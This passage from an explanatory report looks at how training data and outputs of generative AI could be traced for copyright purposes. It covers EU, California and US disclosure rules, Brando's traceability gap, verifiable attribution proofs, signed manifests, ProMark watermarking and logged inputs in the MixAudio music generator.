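| European Parliament resolution | Every copyrighted work used, plus records of web crawling | Adopted in March 2026, not binding |
| US TRAIN Act | Whether a particular owner's works were in the training data | Bill introduced in January 2026 |

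The AI Act's summary covers general-purpose models on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary should describe the public and private datasets, name the large public ones, and explain what the company's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) gathered and when. It should also list the top 10 per cent of the domains the crawlers scraped. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

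A painter with a portfolio on Behance might therefore learn that a company scraped Behance, but not whether it took her pictures. If she shows her work only on her own small website, the site probably won't be on the list. The Commission recommends that companies answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains, but doesn't require them to.

California's law also requires a high-level summary. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) quotes the law's definition of generative AI as AI whose content "emulates the structure and characteristics" of its training data. The definition implies a general link between outputs and training data, but the law doesn't require developers to trace it.

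The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, goes much further. It calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work in the training data. Companies whose systems search the web while answering would also have to keep detailed crawling records, which could help trace some outputs. If a company didn't comply fully, courts would presume it had used a claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. This would help claimants who can't prove access because the developer has withheld or lost its records.

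The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but the resolution has no legal force. In its reply, the Commission promised to explore whether rightsholders need further ways to get information, but it didn't commit to the itemised list or the presumption. The resolution also opposes a flat-rate payment for a global training licence and wants payments to be proportionate to the value of the content. An itemised list would show whom to pay, but not how much each work was worth to the model.

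In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to confirm or deny that it had trained on their works. A developer that ignored the subpoena would be presumed to have copied them. The bill was still in committee when the law firm AGG analysed it in *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*. AGG objects that an owner could benefit from this presumption and still lose the case, because US law hasn't settled whether training requires permission or payment.

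### Why the training process leaves no trail

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee also commissioned a technical analysis of attribution. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, compares a model to a rubber sheet that every training example pulls slightly out of shape. An output is a point on the finished sheet, and nothing on the sheet records which examples pulled that point into place. Brando calls this the "traceability gap" and gives three causes:

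- Training uses random batches of data, so the result depends on the order in which the examples happen to arrive.
- Each parameter combines the influence of many examples.
- Generators have no built-in mechanism for assigning credit, as a scholar does by citing sources.

Better records would help most with the random order of the training data. A developer that saved this order, the random seeds and the training code could repeat a training run, which exact methods such as MAGIC require. But records wouldn't separate the influences that training has combined in each parameter.

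Brando attributes the gap to design choices and too little investment, and thinks research could overcome it. That may be too optimistic for large models, where one source can substitute for another, as with the two harbour paintings.

The analysis recommends that developers check their datasets for copyrighted content, document what they find and give outside auditors enough information to verify it. Brando also wants public money for open auditing tools, common standards for labelling where data came from, and independent tests of attribution methods. Suggested payment schemes include royalties from a common pool for every work in the dataset and royalties weighted by each work's estimated contribution. The common pool could start much sooner because it needs only a reliable list of the works.

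### Who could check an attribution?

What an outsider can verify depends on what the developer hands over.

| What the checker has | What the checker can find out |
|---|---|
| The output and the work | How closely they resemble each other |
| The ability to prompt the model | Whether the model reproduces the work |
| A complete list of training works | Whether the developer used the work |
| The parameters and the training data | Whether the published influence scores follow from the stated formula |
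| The data, the training code and enough computing power | How the model behaves without the work |
| A log of the generation | Which works the system fetched or took as input |

Commercial services don't disclose their training data, as Wührl and colleagues point out. The EU summary falls short of even the complete list.

Full access doesn't solve the problem if the outsider can't afford the computation. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, look for a way to check a company's scores with far less computing power than the company has. As with the linear datamodeling score, the scores should predict the results of training on random subsets:

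prediction for a subset = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

Here a_i is the score of work i, and x_i is 1 if the subset includes that work and −1 if it doesn't. An outsider could train models on a few random subsets and measure the average squared error of the predictions, but that wouldn't show whether better scores exist. In Karchmer and colleagues' example, a company that pays by score calculates the scores correctly, then halves them all to save half the money. The outsider might measure an error of 0.22 and accept it, unaware that the original scores would have given an error of 0.022.

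The outsider therefore has to check that

error of the published scores − error of the best possible scores ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. An existing technique estimates the second error without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on overlapping subsets. The number of trainings it needs grows with 1/ε³, so Karchmer and colleagues shift most of them to the company. The outsider sends the company a list of subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking. The company trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its scores.

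The outsider then repeats the marked training runs and rejects the scores if any resulting model differs from the company's. If they all match, the outsider uses the company's models to estimate both errors. Karchmer and colleagues prove that this works even against a company with unlimited computing power. If the company falsifies many models, the spot checks will probably catch it, and if it falsifies only a few, the estimates remain accurate enough.

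The number of trainings the outsider must run grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and doesn't depend on the number of works. Leaving out constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 100 trainings and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 10,000. Each is a full training run, which takes longer when there is more data. The outsider also needs the whole training set. Nobody is likely to do this for a commercial image generator, but a collecting society might do it for a small or fine-tuned model.

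The tolerance causes a further problem when influence is spread thinly. If every work has an even chance of being in a subset, the difference between the two errors is the sum of the squared changes to the scores:

Σ (published a_i − best a_i)²

Suppose the output measure runs from −1 to 1 and each of 10,000 works has a true score of 0.001. Halving every score adds 10,000 × 0.0005² = 0.0025 to the error, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The company could even set every score to zero, which would add exactly 0.01. To catch the halving, the outsider would need a tolerance below 0.0025, which would take more than 160,000 training runs, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the models most artists worry about, which are large models where no single work matters much.

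### Records made before training

A developer can make its list of training files harder to dispute by signing it before training starts. For each file, a program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer records each hash with the file's origin and licence, then signs and dates the whole list, called a manifest. Any later change to the manifest invalidates the signature.

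Writing about music, the law firm Venable (2026) argues for recording such information as early as possible instead of reconstructing it after a release. It adds that existing standards don't solve attribution by themselves. These include C2PA, an open standard for recording the origin and edit history of digital content. A signature shows that nobody has changed the manifest, but not that it is complete. A developer could leave out a pirated library and still produce a valid signature. An exact hash also fails to match a resized or cropped copy, so a painter who searched for her original file could miss the copy that the developer downloaded from a shopping site.

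A manifest covers the training set as a whole. Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024), in *ProMark*, try to carry the record through to each output. They sort the training images into groups, such as one for each artist, and give each group its own code of 160 ones and zeros. A program turns the code into a faint pattern W, the watermark, and adds it to every image in the group:

marked image = image + m × W

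where m sets the watermark's strength. While the generator learns from the marked images, a separate network tries to read the code in its output. The training error includes a penalty for getting the code wrong:

training error = ordinary error + 2 × error in the code

When the finished model generates a picture, the program reads the picture's code and credits the group whose code matches the most digits. The table compares the program's results at 30 per cent strength with those of a CLIP similarity search.

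| Groups | Test pictures | ProMark | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 artists | Marked artworks | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| 28 art styles | Marked artworks | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | Marked photographs | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | New pictures | 87.3% | 41.0% |

The tests on existing pictures favoured ProMark. Asnani and colleagues added the right watermark to each test picture, partly covered the picture with noise and had the model restore it, so the noisy picture sometimes still contained the watermark. The test on new pictures is more convincing because the model had to produce the watermark itself. For this test, the researchers used a version of the generator that takes a category label, and they counted a result as correct if its watermark matched the label.

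The method also works with many small groups. With 65,536 groups of 24 stock images each, it identified the right group 82 per cent of the time, although the images within a group were near-duplicates. In another test with 500 groups, cutting the number of images per group from 700 to 10 lowered accuracy by only 2.5 per cent, which matters for artists with small portfolios.

Asnani and colleagues describe the attribution as causal, but their tests don't establish that. They didn't remove a group of training pictures and retrain the model to see whether the outputs with that group's code changed. Without the penalty for wrong codes, attribution accuracy fell from 100 to 2 per cent, so the watermark doesn't pass into an output simply because the model learned from an artist's pictures. Training teaches the model to add a code to whatever it generates, and it could learn to put Monet's code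 on any misty river, including one it had learned from Sisley.

A single code also can't describe a picture that draws on several groups. Asnani and colleagues put a watermark for the medium on one half of the image and a watermark for the subject on the other, and the program read both correctly 84.7 per cent of the time. *TokenTrace* (2026) instead hides the codes in the prompt and the starting noise, and lets the user ask about one concept in the picture at a time. Neither approach measures how much each group contributed.

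### Logging the music that goes in

Other researchers propose recording what a system uses while it generates. *Attribution-by-design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems that record the provenance of the music that guides a generation. *From Generation to Attribution* describes a system with a database that holds music in small pieces called blocks. Whenever an AI agent uses a block, the system logs the use and can pay the owner immediately.

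Such a log shows that the system used a recording, but the recording may have had no effect on the result. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* tests whether logged recordings affect the output of MixAudio, a generator from the South Korean company Neutune. MixAudio accepts no text. For each stem (the track of one instrument), the user supplies a short recording as a prompt. The user can also supply a mix of existing stems as context for the new ones. The system logs both. It associates the prompt with rights in the recording and the context with rights in the composition, on the theory that the prompt determines timbre and the context determines harmony.

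To test the theory, the researchers replaced one input, kept the other and generated the stem again. They did the same with ACE-Step, an open music generator that accepts similar inputs. The timbre score is about 0.66 for unrelated clips and about 0.92 for a stem and its own input. The harmony score is about 0.02 for unrelated clips and about 0.20 for a stem and its own input.

| Input replaced | Similarity measured | MixAudio, before and after | ACE-Step, before and after |
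|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63, 0.89 | 0.69, 0.85 |
| Prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00, 0.21 | 0.00, 0.06 |
| Context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.06 |
| Context | Timbre, to the prompt | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.87 |

MixAudio's stems followed both the prompt and the context, while ACE-Step's followed the prompt but hardly followed the context's harmony. If ACE-Step's operator kept the same kind of log and paid composers for the context, it would pay them for music that had little effect on the stems' harmony. Swapping inputs is a removal test that takes seconds, because it changes a finished model's inputs rather than its training data.

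The model could still reproduce a training track that nobody supplied as input. The researchers searched the training set for close matches to 994 generated stems. Three of them listened to the 171 stems that at least one of four search tools had flagged, and confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 cases, the match was a second copy of the prompt's own recording, whose owner was already listed in the log. The remaining stem reproduced a recording whose owner wasn't listed. The model reproduced that recording all eight times the researchers repeated the generation with the same inputs and different seeds, but never when they left out the context.

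One unrecorded copy in 994 is encouraging, but the true number could be higher. The listeners heard only flagged stems, the audit left out bass and drums, and the system doesn't generate vocals, so nobody could prompt it with lyrics as GEMA did with Suno. The researchers also work for or with the company and did the judging themselves, so an outside audit would be useful.

The larger gap is that the log omits the owners of training tracks unless the user happens to choose their recordings. If a user supplies two seconds of guitar, the log records who owns that recording, but not who owns the other guitar tracks from which the model learned how to continue the part. Neutune has licensed its catalogue for training as well as for use in the service, so it could pay for training separately. The log can't help divide that payment, because it doesn't record how much each training track mattered.

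### Cost, secrecy and models that already exist

A developer could list the address and hash of every file it used and leave the owners to search for their works. This would address an objection developers can raise, that an itemised list is impossible to compile because copyright arises without registration, so no register shows which files on the web are protected or who owns them. Common Crawl, a source of much training data, contains over 300 billion web pages, according to the California Legislature, but listing the files used would cost little compared with training, because the developer's software has to read every one anyway. The European Commission is studying a registry that uses fingerprints of the content to record which owners have opted out of AI training. The same technique could match altered copies to their originals.

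Companies also treat the choice of training data as a trade secret. In a resolution, the European Parliament rejects that claim for information that only identifies whose content a company used, but it also asks for a balance between trade secrets and transparency. As a compromise, it suggests that a trusted body, such as the EU's intellectual property office, notify the owners. Subpoenas under the TRAIN Act would reveal even less, since a developer would answer only about the works of the person asking. Both approaches depend on developers answering honestly, and a manifest signed before training would make a false answer easier to expose.

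Licensing deals don't remove the need for such records. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) notes that an agreement between companies doesn't establish where all of a model's training data came from, or that the musicians consented.

Some kinds of record may also make the output worse. With ProMark's watermarks, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose by about a third, from 13.28 to 17.63, though Asnani and colleagues call the loss negligible. A stronger watermark is easier to read but more visible, so a company would have to accept lower picture quality to get more reliable credit. MixAudio doesn't take text prompts, which most people use to direct music generators. Its developers suggest using the text to search for a suitable licensed recording, which would then serve as the prompt. MixAudio's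 music scored higher than ACE-Step's for quality, but the developers didn't test whether a text-based version of MixAudio would sound better.

A developer that kept its files for an existing model can still publish a list, though outsiders have less reason to trust it without a dated signature. Asnani and colleagues can also add watermarks by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. The model would then learn which code to put on which kind of picture, but the codes would not show where it originally learned to make such pictures.
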